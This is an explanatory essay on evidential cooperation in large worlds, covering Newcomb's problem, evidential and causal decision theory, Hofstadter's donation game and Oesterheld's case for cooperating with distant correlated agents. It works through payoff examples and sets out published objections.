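# Evidential cooperation in large worlds, and whether it is a reason to simulate other civilisations

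## Choices as evidence, and a universe with many deciders

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory about how to treat agents one can never interact with. It assumes that the universe contains a vast number of such agents, and that some of them make decisions in much the same way as a given person on Earth. If that person decides to give weight to the values of these distant strangers, the decision is evidence that some of them are also giving weight to the person's values. Defenders of ECL count this evidence as a reason to cooperate.

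Cooperators need to know what the others value, and some writers have concluded that one way to find out would be to run a civilisation simulation, a computation detailed enough to reproduce how a civilisation develops, possibly with conscious inhabitants. The part most worth simulating would be the pivotal period, when a civilisation settles its lasting values and who holds power. Some authors call this period the "hinge of history".

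Both arguments depend on the premise that a choice can matter because of what it indicates, as well as what it causes. Philosophers have disputed that premise for more than fifty years, and much of the dispute has been about a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Nozick named the puzzle after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both.

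Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, ignoring what it merely indicates. Under either rule the agent computes an expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The disagreement is over which probabilities belong in the sum:

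- EDT: value of act A = Σ P(S given A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: value of act A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Here U is the value of an outcome, S ranges over possible states of the world, and K ranges over possible states of everything the act cannot influence.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected payoffs for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. To an evidential reasoner, one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and both boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. A causal reasoner assigns the same probability, q, to the 1,000,000 being in the box whichever act she considers. One box is then worth 1,000,000q and both are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both whatever the value of q. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

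Now replace the predictor with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again, and with the figures that Yudkowsky and Soares chose, the two puzzles share a single table of payoffs:

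| The agent's act | Box full, or twin cooperates | Box empty, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, or cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes, or defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal reasoner defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they each get $1,000. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too, and two evidential reasoners get $1 million each.

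Exact copies are a limiting case, and ECL depends on whether the argument still works for agents who are less alike. This likeness is usually called correlation, meaning how much one agent's choice changes the probability it should give to another agent's choice. Schwarz gives an example with two prisoners. Both serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. She then expects to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses, so an evidential reasoner stays silent. At 60% confidence, she expects 3.8 years for silence and 3 for confession, so she confesses. Silence is better only when her confidence is above two thirds, so accepting EDT does not commit anyone to cooperating with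 everyone who is a bit like them.

Two newer theories also support cooperation with a copy. One is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The twins compute the same function, so an FDT agent cooperates. She differs from a simple evidential reasoner when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The simple evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision or anyone's prediction of it.

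Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looks best from before it made any observations, where a policy is a complete plan assigning an action to each possible observation. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Paying now just loses you $100, but an updateless reasoner pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

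### The donation game

The founding text of ECL is Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Oesterheld stays neutral among the theories on which correlated agents should cooperate, and opens with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without conferring. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Every player cares only about her own bank balance, and the organiser has chosen them all because they think similarly and rationally in odd situations like this one.

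| Your answer | The other nineteen | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C | all C | $38 |
| D | all D | $5 |
| D | all C | $43 |
| C | all D | $0 |

Defecting is worth $5 more than cooperating against any fixed set of answers, so a causal reasoner defects. For an evidential reasoner, write p for the chance that any one of the others cooperates given that she cooperates, and r for the same chance given that she defects. Her expected payoffs are:

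- cooperate: 19 × $2 × p = $38p
- defect: $5 + 19 × $2 × r = $5 + $38r

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 38p is greater than 5 + 38r, or equivalently when p − r is greater than 5/38, about 0.13. So she should cooperate if doing so raises each other player's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points, whatever that chance would be if she defected. Suppose she thinks each of the others is 30% likely to cooperate if she defects and 50% likely if she cooperates. Her expected payoff is then $19 from cooperating and $16.40 from defecting, so she cooperates even though she expects half of the others to defect.

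The threshold also falls as the number of players grows, so a weak resemblance can be enough when there are many of them. With N others, the threshold is 5/(2N). With one other player it is 2.5, which no probability can reach. This is the right result, because two people who each give up $5 to hand the other $2 are worse off however alike they are. With a thousand others the threshold is 0.25 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.00025 percentage points.

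That last step depends on each C paying $2 to every other player, however many there are. If each C instead paid a fixed $38, split among the other players, the threshold would stay at 5/38 for any number of players. ECL is closer to the $2-each rule when cooperating means benefiting a set of values, since a reduction in suffering, for example, counts in full for everyone, anywhere, who wants less suffering.

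Hofstadter's own argument was bolder and did not rely on degrees of correlation. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13. Both will get 39, and nobody thinks they must be secretly linked. If there is a rational answer to the letter, all rational players will reach it, so the only possible outcomes are all C and all D, and everyone prefers all C. Hofstadter used the term superrationality for cooperating because others who reason alike will reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because in real life no authority certifies the players as rational. He also doubts that actual correlations are nearly as strong as those in the thought experiments.

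Hofstadter also tried it out on twenty friends, writing to them on behalf of *Scientific American* with real money at stake. He reported the result in his June 1983 column, reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), *Metamagical Themas*. His payoffs differed from those in the later version. Each player in effect played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

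Hofstadter was dismayed, and the cooperators' reasons gave him little comfort. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The most telling reply came from Scott Buresh, who assumed that the others were reasoning as he was. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, and worked out that his best reply was to defect. He used his own inclinations as evidence about the others, but did not treat his final decision to defect as evidence that they would defect too.

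Twenty friends of one columnist are a small sample, and whether people reason superrationally is a separate question from whether they should. The payoffs also gave much less reason to cooperate than those in the donation game. By the same algebra as before, to favour cooperating, an evidential reasoner who thought the others 30% likely to cooperate if she defected would have had to think them more than 73% likely to do so if she cooperated. That is a rise of 43 points, compared with 13 in Oesterheld's version, so even a convinced evidential reasoner could have defected.

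Laboratory results that Oesterheld cites are more favourable to the idea. Players in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know the other's choice. A consistent causal reasoner would defect in every case. People could be half-consciously treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's, which would explain the lower rate, but wishful thinking would also produce it.

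### Where the other deciders would be

Oesterheld thinks superrationality does not matter much on Earth, because correlations between people are usually too weak and there is too much other evidence about their behaviour. The case for ECL requires many more agents than Earth has, so it depends on a large world, meaning any universe or set of universes with a vast number of agents who cannot affect one another.

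Astronomers can see only as far as light has had time to travel since the Big Bang, and nothing suggests that matter ends at that limit. Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, remarks that it would be an uncanny coincidence if the observable universe were all there is. Measurements also show that space is flat, or very nearly so, on the largest observable scales. The simplest flat space is infinite, although an enormous finite universe would look the same from inside.

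Several hypotheses would each supply the deciders, and ECL needs only one of them to be true:

- **Infinite space.** If space is infinite and matter fills it in roughly the way it does nearby, then anything with a non-zero chance of arising in a given region arises in infinitely many regions, and that includes civilisations. Oesterheld quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called this the simplest and most popular cosmological model.
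- **Eternal inflation.** On this theory the rapid expansion that preceded the familiar Big Bang never stops everywhere at once. It keeps producing separate "bubble" universes, which may differ in their particles and physical constants. Many would be barren, but their number has no limit.
- **Everett branches.** On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Branches that split off recently contain near-copies of people now alive. Such people are the likeliest to decide alike, though they also want much the same things and so have less to offer one another.

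Oesterheld adds cyclic models, in which civilisations succeed one another as the universe endlessly expands and collapses, and the philosophical view that every possible world is real.

The support for these hypotheses is uneven. In informal polls, mostly decades old, the share of physicists who agreed with many-worlds ranged from 10% to 50%. Infinite space has wider support, but no measurement could establish it, because every measurement covers a finite region. We have also seen no sign of extraterrestrial life, so civilisations may be extremely rare. If they are, even a big universe might not contain many of them, unless it is big enough to make up for their rarity.

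Oesterheld replies to such doubts by arguing that someone who gives a large world only a 50% chance should still let that possibility dominate her decisions, because her choice is correlated with many more choices if the world is large. He concedes that this argument fails for some values, because a person who cares about average welfare has more influence in a small universe. An infinite number of agents also causes problems for calculating expected value.

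### The idea and its names

The argument for cooperating with similar reasoners appeared in philosophy journals before Hofstadter named and popularised it in 1983. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) has what Oesterheld considers the fullest treatment before his own. Drescher called the idea "subjunctive reciprocity" and saw it as a general justification for altruism, even towards those who cannot return the favour. He discussed Everett's branches in the same book but did not connect them to this idea. Paul Almond made such a connection in 2010 and gave a few examples of how one might exploit the correlation between one's own decisions and those of other civilisations. Nick Bostrom touched on the possibility in 2014. Oesterheld developed these ideas into a detailed position in August 2017 and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*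 now lists the work as evidential cooperation in large worlds and adds that it is no longer among the centre's research priorities. Richard Ngo keeps the name MSR in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* to avoid implying that only evidential decision theory can motivate the cooperation.

Ngo also mentions "acausal trade" as a name for the idea, but that term is most useful for the whole family of exchanges between agents who cannot affect one another. ECL is one kind. Another is simulation-based trade, in which one party predicts or simulates the other and makes its own behaviour depend on the result. ECL requires much less, because a cooperator uses its own decision as evidence of what the others will do, in place of a separate prediction or simulation. This is why Gloor and Oesterheld think that present-day humans could already take part.

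## The argument for cooperating with agents one can never meet

Set out in steps, Oesterheld's case for taking part has five premises:

1. The universe contains a vast number of agents who can never affect one another.
2. Some of these agents decide in much the same way as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
3. Some of the agents who decide as we do want different things.
4. They and we sometimes have the chance to do a great deal for each other's values at little cost to our own.
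5. They and we care about what happens in distant parts of the universe.

The conclusion is that each of us should promote the others' values whenever such a chance comes up, because doing so is evidence that they are promoting ours. This inference needs a decision theory on which that evidence is a reason to act, such as EDT or FDT. A causal decision theorist can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

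The argument fails if any of its premises is false. In a small universe, we would have little reason to expect that anyone reasons as we do but has different values, whereas such agents are likely to exist among enough civilisations. If nobody decided as we do, helping strangers would benefit only them, because our choice would give us no evidence about theirs. If everyone who decided as we do also shared our values, they would already be pursuing our goals, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that no trade is then possible. If helping others always required a large sacrifice of our own goals, our values would lose as much as they gained. An agent who cares only about her own surroundings gains nothing from a favour done in another galaxy.

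Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. Near-copies have little to offer one another, while a creature with alien goals has more to offer but may reason quite differently. ECL depends on agents who reason much as a person does but have very different goals. Oesterheld expects many such agents to exist, while DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

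### A suffering reducer and an art lover

Oesterheld illustrates the argument with an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering. Her world has very little of it left, so further effort would produce just 1 unit of value by her standards. With the same effort, she could produce 100 units for distant cooperators who care about other things as well, for instance by founding a society whose members live happily, make art, do science and treat each other kindly. Without cooperation, she would choose the 1 unit.

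An agent somewhere else cares mainly about art and about how interesting things are. Her world already has most of what could interest her, but it also has wars, lonely people, blood sports and wild animals in misery. She could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values. Suppose her figures are also 1 and 100, and that the two agents think alike. Each gains 1 unit if both serve their own values, and 100 if they serve each other's. They will never learn what the other chose, but each can treat their own choice as evidence of the other's.

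The gain comes from diminishing returns. Each agent has already done the easy things for her own values, but not the easy things for the other's. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, and spending x units on a value in one world produces √x units of benefit. If each agent spends everything on her own value, that value gets √100 = 10 units of benefit in her world and none in the other. If both split their resources evenly between the two values, each value gets √50 in each world, or about 14.1 in total. Both agents are then 41% better off, provided they care equally about benefits in either world. Treutlein uses the same square-root curve in one of his models and finds larger gains with a logarithmic curve, on which returns diminish faster.

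### When helping is worth the cost

Oesterheld also derives a general condition for n agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated, so that all of them help or none do. Each can produce either b_own units for her own values or b_other units for each of k cooperators picked at random from the n.

- If she keeps the benefit for herself, so does everyone else. She gets b_own, and the others' choices do nothing for her.
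- If she helps, all n agents help. Each of them has a k/n chance of picking her as a beneficiary, so she expects n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is therefore better exactly when k × b_other is greater than b_own. When each agent can help only one other, she should do so whenever she can produce more for the other's values than for her own, which means her own values get no priority. The number of cooperators cancels out, and the number of defectors isn't part of the calculation.

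This result assumes a lot of symmetry. All the agents must face the same decision with the same payoffs, and their benefits must be measurable on a common scale. Their goals must be unrelated, so that helping one agent neither helps nor harms the others on average. Their values must also benefit equally from what happens in other worlds, and every cooperator must be equally likely to be picked. Oesterheld calls these assumptions unrealistic and uses them only to show how much the argument could matter.

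As in the donation game, the weaker the correlation, the larger the benefit must be relative to the cost. When two agents can each help the other, b_other must be greater than b_own/(p − r), where p − r is again how much one agent's helping raises the chance that the other helps. If each agent is 80% likely to choose as the other does, p − r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit to the other must be more than 5/3 of the cost. The suffering reducer's ratio is 100 to 1, so her helping needs to raise the chance that the other helps by only slightly more than one percentage point.

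The simple derivation ignores the fact that some agents share the same values. When a person decides to help others, her decision is evidence that agents with different values are helping hers, but also that agents who share her values are helping others instead. Treutlein weighs this gain against this loss by how common the person believes each kind of agent to be. In a large world, both are much larger than whatever she gives up in her own region.

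In an example with two value systems, helping costs the helper's values 1 unit and gives the other side's values 5. If half of the agents hold each set of values, both sides gain when everyone helps, because each side's values get 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units per agent in the population, against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 when nobody helps. If 90% of agents hold the first set, the majority loses, because its values get 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units when everyone helps and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when nobody does. The minority's values rise from 0.1 to 4.5 units. The majority would gain from mutual help only if the benefit were more than nine times the cost. Cooperators in unequal positions therefore need better terms than "always help where you can do more good", and setting those terms is a separate bargaining problem.

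Inequality could also weaken the correlation itself. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor lists ways in which potential cooperators differ: how common their values are, how easy those values are to benefit, how much others know about them, and how mature their civilisations are. Two people who reason identically might still reach different answers if one has far more to lose. Gloor answers that they can correlate on a more abstract decision, namely which general procedure for cooperating to adopt, even when that procedure leads them to quite different acts. This preserves the argument but makes it much harder to apply, and Gloor thinks it fair to question whether humans could get the details right enough to gain anything.

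### Helping those who cannot help back

In Oesterheld's derivation, the agents who help a cooperator need not be the ones she helps. Ordinary cooperation, by contrast, depends on favours being returned. Oesterheld uses a series of games to distinguish the two.

In the donation circle, six players sit in a ring. Each can answer C to give $5 to the next player or D to keep $2 for herself. If the players repeat the game and can see past choices, self-interested causal reasoners could sustain cooperation by each copying what the previous player last did. But this is fragile, because a single player who doesn't pass the favour on breaks the chain, so that no one's cooperation is returned. Evidential reasoners can cooperate even in a single round, as long as each thinks her choice is good evidence of what the player before her chooses. If their choices are perfectly correlated, they get $5 each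 by cooperating and $2 each by defecting.

If the ring is cut open, it becomes a ladder, with the players in a long line and none of them knowing her place in it. A can help B and B can help C, but B can never help A, so favours can't be returned however often the game is repeated. Correlated players still do better by cooperating. With a hundred of them, each has a 99% chance of having someone before her, so she expects 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 if she cooperates and $2 if she defects.

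The result changes if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody before her and so no reason to cooperate. The second can work this out, expects nothing from the first, and defects too. The third reasons the same way about the second, and so on, until every player defects. Players therefore do better not knowing their positions, unless they are updateless. Updateless players still cooperate when they know, because they follow the policy that looked best before anyone learned her position.

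Relations between civilisations would be more complex than a line. In a third game, each player who cooperates gives $2 to at least three people further down the list, and each who defects keeps $5. This is the general condition with k = 3, since a typical player expects at least $6 from cooperation, more than the $5 from defecting. We can think of the players high on the list as powerful civilisations and those lower down as weak ones. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilisation who finds a primitive one and could destroy it for its resources. She does not know whether still more advanced civilisations exist. If she thinks their leaders reason as she does, sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that a stronger one would spare hers.

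Knowledge and concern, like power, can be one-sided. Oesterheld's example is Luca, who believes that ordinary computation can never produce consciousness and who cares mainly about conscious experience. He thinks there are entire universes that run as computations. In his view, their inhabitants feel nothing, but they can reason about decision problems much as he does, and they may care about what happens in his universe. They can do nothing for him, because he does not care what happens in their universes. He has found easy ways to promote their values in his own. Oesterheld thinks he should use them, because other agents, whom Luca cannot help, may be deciding whether to help him.

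Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, concludes from this that a cooperator should help whichever values she is best placed to help, and expect whoever is best placed to help her own values to do so.

She can leave out one group, the agents who would never cooperate on these grounds. Doing so gives her no evidence that other cooperators will leave her out, because the rule excludes only non-cooperators. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) similarly says that it would be foolish to cooperate with causal decision theorists in such situations, because they would not return the favour. But a rule of helping only those who can repay would be dangerous, because a cooperator who adopted it would have evidence that others were adopting it too, including the powerful agents whom she could never repay.

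This makes ECL a poor substitute for ordinary morality. Young children and animals do not reason superrationally, and neither do convinced causal decision theorists, so the argument gives no direct reason to care about their interests. Oesterheld does care about them, and concludes that superrationality could explain at most part of morality. The exclusion may be milder in practice, because cooperators promote each other's values. If many of them care about animals, the others have an indirect reason to promote animal welfare.

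### Why nobody can exempt herself

If one person's decision is evidence about what others will do, it can seem that she should look for a decision that would get everyone else to serve her. Oesterheld's example of this reasoning is Dennis, a player in the donation game who proposes the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If all twenty players followed it, he would get $43, compared with $38 if everyone cooperated.

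But Dennis proposes his rule because he would like to be the only defector, and the other players each want that for themselves. Dana, who thinks as he does, has the same reason to propose "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". So if Dennis adopts his rule, he should expect the others to adopt theirs, and then everyone defects and gets $5.

Oesterheld bases this reply on the general principle that acting for some reason is no evidence about agents to whom that reason does not matter. By the same principle, the reply could fail if most players never thought of exempting themselves. If eighteen of the other nineteen would cooperate without considering an exemption, Dennis's defection would be evidence only about the nineteenth, so he would gain $5 by defecting and risk at most $2. The reply therefore requires the players to be about equally cunning. That is plausible for agents who reached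 cooperation through abstract argument, since they have probably also thought of exempting themselves, but less plausible for people who cooperate out of habit or kindness.

Pretending to cooperate does not help either. In ordinary cooperation, a convincing pretence can bring as much reward as real cooperation, while a favour that nobody notices brings none. Distant cooperators will never see either one. Someone who talks a lot about cooperation but puts little effort into it has evidence that her counterparts are doing the same.

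Gloor describes a subtler kind of exemption, "superrationalizing", that is easier to fall into. People do this when they pick a rule that seems fair to them but that they like because of their own position. Gloor imagines two camps. The Straightforwardists have priorities that most cooperators share, so they are content with the crude rule of benefiting the largest number of value systems. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and fear being overlooked, so they take great care over obscure value systems and hope that others will too. Both make Dennis's mistake. The Complicatedists are careful because their own values are rare, and agents with common values don't have that reason. Each camp's choice is instead evidence that others are also choosing rules that suit themselves.

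### Whose values can take part

Reasoning in the right way is not enough to make someone a useful partner. Oesterheld adds five conditions:

1. She must care about the state of the world, and not only about her own acts and experiences.
2. She must care about places where other cooperators live.
3. Others must be able to work out what she values in enough detail.
4. Some of them must have the means to promote it.
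5. Everyone must end up better off when all cooperators behave this way.

The first condition rules out a person whose only moral aim is to avoid doing wrong herself, since good outcomes elsewhere would not count as a gain for her. But Oesterheld points out that someone who refuses to kill usually also wants other people to commit fewer murders. That wish is about the state of the world, and distant cooperators could act on it. The condition therefore need not exclude deontologists and virtue ethicists, who give more weight to duties or character than consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, published in 2014, 44.1% described themselves as deontologists or virtue ethicists and 23.6% as consequentialists.

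Caring about distant places may be rarer. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, yet they give little to charities that save children far away, and they may care even less about people in another universe. Ignorance of other worlds is less of an obstacle. Civilisations in a universe with very simple laws might see no reason to believe in other universes and so cooperate only among themselves. Although they could not knowingly help us, we could still help them, for the same reason that Luca helps the inhabitants of his computed universes.

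The condition that others can work out what she values is harder to meet. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by nearly all of them could still be almost worthless. For example, a mind that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience for ever. If other species' values are also fragile, well-meant help could easily fail to give them what they value. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the problem, since endless repeated happiness would still be much better than a world full of suffering. He also notes that a cooperator does not have to satisfy any particular species. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, help that is slightly wrong for one species will suit another, but if they form small clusters with wide gaps between them, it may suit nobody. Oesterheld has no evidence that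 settles which is true.

The forum post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts that any human should in theory take part in ECL. To behave differently in practice, though, people would have to know what their counterparts value, how common each set of values is, and what to do about it, and the post calls the arguments that we can know these things very questionable. Oesterheld answers a similar objection by saying that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth already disagree a great deal, so nobody should assume that her own values are the usual ones. This is a fair answer to someone who would default to her own values, but it doesn't tell her what to do instead, and she still understands her own values better than anyone else's.

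Sometimes we can know what another civilisation values and still be unable to help. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a clever species who think a lot about cooperation between similar reasoners but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs cannot exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do here could make a difference to them. He also describes a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want interesting theorems to be known somewhere, and who gain nothing when a second civilisation discovers the same ones. They would probably have already found any theorem we could prove.

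For the last condition, Oesterheld imagines two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants only paperclips and the other by a king who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. If every ton makes the same number of paperclips or staples, however much steel is used, cooperation gains them nothing. When both rulers split their steel evenly, fifty tons go into paperclips in each universe, and the total of a hundred tons is what the queen would have used by herself. If production becomes more efficient with scale, sharing does harm. For example, if output is the square of the tons used, the queen gets 100² = 10,000 paperclips by ignoring the king, but only 2 × 50² = 5,000 when both split their steel evenly.

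Oesterheld doubts that cooperators do best by each sticking to her own goals, even though real economies reward specialisation, because money, political influence and other general resources are useful for almost any goal. Someone who has built them up for one purpose can use them for another. But few agents are likely to have already built up knowledge of what distant strangers want.

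## Whether agents with different values decide alike

Oesterheld expects a person's decision to reveal little about any particular stranger's, but he thinks the number of strangers makes up for this. He reasons that if a person's decision to cooperate makes each of a billion other agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators than if she defects.

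This can look like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the price. Oesterheld replies that the reward here is close to certain, provided the other agents mostly decide independently of one another. He compares them to a million balls in a box, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is probably some other colour, but the box almost certainly holds plenty of blue ones. If each of a billion agents has an independent 1% chance of being someone whose choice matches the decision-maker's, the number who match will almost certainly be within 10,000 of ten million.

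Nguyen and Aldred discuss the same worry in a forum post of objections and replies, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. They think cooperating would be a gamble only if the correlations either all held or all failed. A person would then have a 99% chance of matching nobody and a 1% chance of matching everybody. The expected number of matches would still be ten million, but she would nearly always gain nothing. They see little reason to believe the correlations are linked in this way unless one is already very confident in CDT.

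Large numbers can therefore make up for weak correlations. But they multiply the losses from cooperating as well as the gains, and the figure of ten million leaves out those losses.

### Counting the agents who share one's values

When a person helps agents with different values, she gets evidence that agents who share her values are doing the same, at the expense of their common goals. This is the main drawback of helping, and Treutlein weighs it against the gain. The examples in the previous section that included this loss assumed that everyone helps or nobody does. When correlations are weaker, whether helping serves her goals overall depends on how strongly her decision correlates with the decisions of agents who share her values, compared with those of agents who don't.

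Imagine two groups of a billion agents each, with different values. Any agent can give up 1 unit of what her own group values to produce 3 units of what the other group values. Write w for how much her decision to help raises the probability that another member of her own group helps, and a for how much it raises the probability that a member of the other group helps. By her own standards, the expected change if she helps is:

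(3 × a × 1 billion) − (1 × w × 1 billion) − 1

The first term is the gain, by her values, from extra helpers in the other group, and the second is the loss from extra helpers in her own. The final 1 is her personal sacrifice, which is negligible here. So helping is worthwhile by her values when 3a is greater than w, meaning that the correlation across the groups is more than a third of the correlation within them.

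| Correlation within her group (w) | Correlation across groups (a) | Gain | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 30 million | 20 million | +10 million |
| 5 points | 1 point | 30 million | 50 million | −20 million |
| 50 points | 10 points | 300 million | 500 million | −200 million |
| 0.002 points | 0.001 points | 30,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |

The first two rows both include Oesterheld's ten million extra cooperators, but in the second she ends up worse off. In the third row, she is ten times as correlated with the other group and does worse still. In the last row, both correlations are a thousand times weaker than in the first, yet she still gains. Whether she should help depends only on the ratio of the two correlations, though their absolute level affects how much is at stake.

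When there are only two agents, the absolute level does matter. *Appendix: What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, a companion document to a forum post on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, works through a case with the same stakes. Alice and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Alice thinks their decisions may be linked, in which case Bob will do whatever she does. If they are not linked, he cooperates at some fixed rate. She should cooperate if the chance of a link is above one third, whatever that rate is.

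The chance that an unlinked Bob cooperates doesn't affect the threshold, because his cooperation is worth 3 to Alice whichever choice she makes. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, his cooperation is worth 3 to her when she cooperates and 4 when she defects. The threshold then lies between a third and a half, depending on how likely an unlinked Bob is to cooperate. Oesterheld considers the simpler kind of payoff more natural for distant agents, since they cannot interact.

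A person's copies also matter under the ratio condition. In the two-group example, her values lose 1 unit whenever a copy helps the other group, so her correlation with her copies counts against helping. Nguyen and Aldred, however, remark that her influence on exact copies has no bearing on what she should do, because the copies share her values. Suppose that near-copies make up 1% of the agents with her values and always choose as she does, and that her correlation with everyone else is one point, whatever they value. Her average correlation with her own side is then about 2 points, and helping benefits her values on balance. If near-copies make up 5% of her side, the average is about 6 points, and helping harms her values on balance. The break-even share is about 2%, and the actual share is unknown.

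### Partners in unequal positions

Real cooperators would not all face the same choice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when agents with different opportunities could still benefit from cooperating. In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Alice gains on average if Bob's agreed transfer is more than $2, and Bob gains on average if it is less than $2.50. At $2.33, both expect to gain about $0.17.

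Finnveden then turns to a large world. Alice wants only paperclips, but where she lives a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants only staples, and either item costs him $6. So Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. Each thinks that cooperating raises the other's chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points.

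If Alice and Bob are the only two agents, they cannot make a deal. Alice's choice raises the probability that Bob delivers by only 10 percentage points, so she would need him to promise more than ten paperclips for each one she gives up. He would promise at most 0.6.

Now suppose there are also a vast number of agents in Alice's position and an equal number in Bob's, each with a correlation of 20 points with those who share their values. For every paperclip that an agent on Alice's side gives up, her side gains if each agent on Bob's side makes more than two (0.1 × 2 = 0.2 × 1), and Bob's side gains if each makes less than three (0.1 × 6 = 0.2 × 3). Both sides therefore benefit from any number between two and three, although nobody's correlation with the other side has increased.

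The general condition for a worthwhile deal is:

(a₁ ÷ w₁) × (a₂ ÷ w₂) × L₁ × L₂ > 1

For each side, a is its members' correlation with the other side and w is their correlation with their own side. L is their leverage, which is how much they can produce for the other side's values for each unit they give up of their own. In the paperclip example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5. In the two-group example, both leverages are 3, so the condition again requires a to be more than a third of w.

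Finnveden expects the two correlation ratios to multiply to less than 1 in any reasonable situation, because agents are generally more correlated with those who resemble them. Leverage has to compensate. If both ratios are one tenth, the two leverages must multiply to more than 100, and if both are one thousandth, to more than a million.

The condition does not depend on the number of agents on each side, because the terms can adjust to it. If Alice's side outnumbers Bob's by ten to one, each agent on Bob's side must make between 20 and 30 paperclips for each one that an agent on Alice's side gives up. Such terms would also help the 90% majority in the earlier example, which lost out when everyone simply helped. But the smaller side must be able to make that many, and both sides have to agree on how many agents each side has. They might not, because, as Finnveden notes, agents could reasonably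 take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common.

### Reasons to expect correlation to follow values

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the decisions of humans or early AI systems, and probably even those of advanced superintelligences. One of DiGiovanni's reasons is that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. The argument for ECL can fail for this reason even if the correlation between agents with different values is above zero. In the two-group example, an agent who is four times as correlated with her own side as with the other already does harm by helping.

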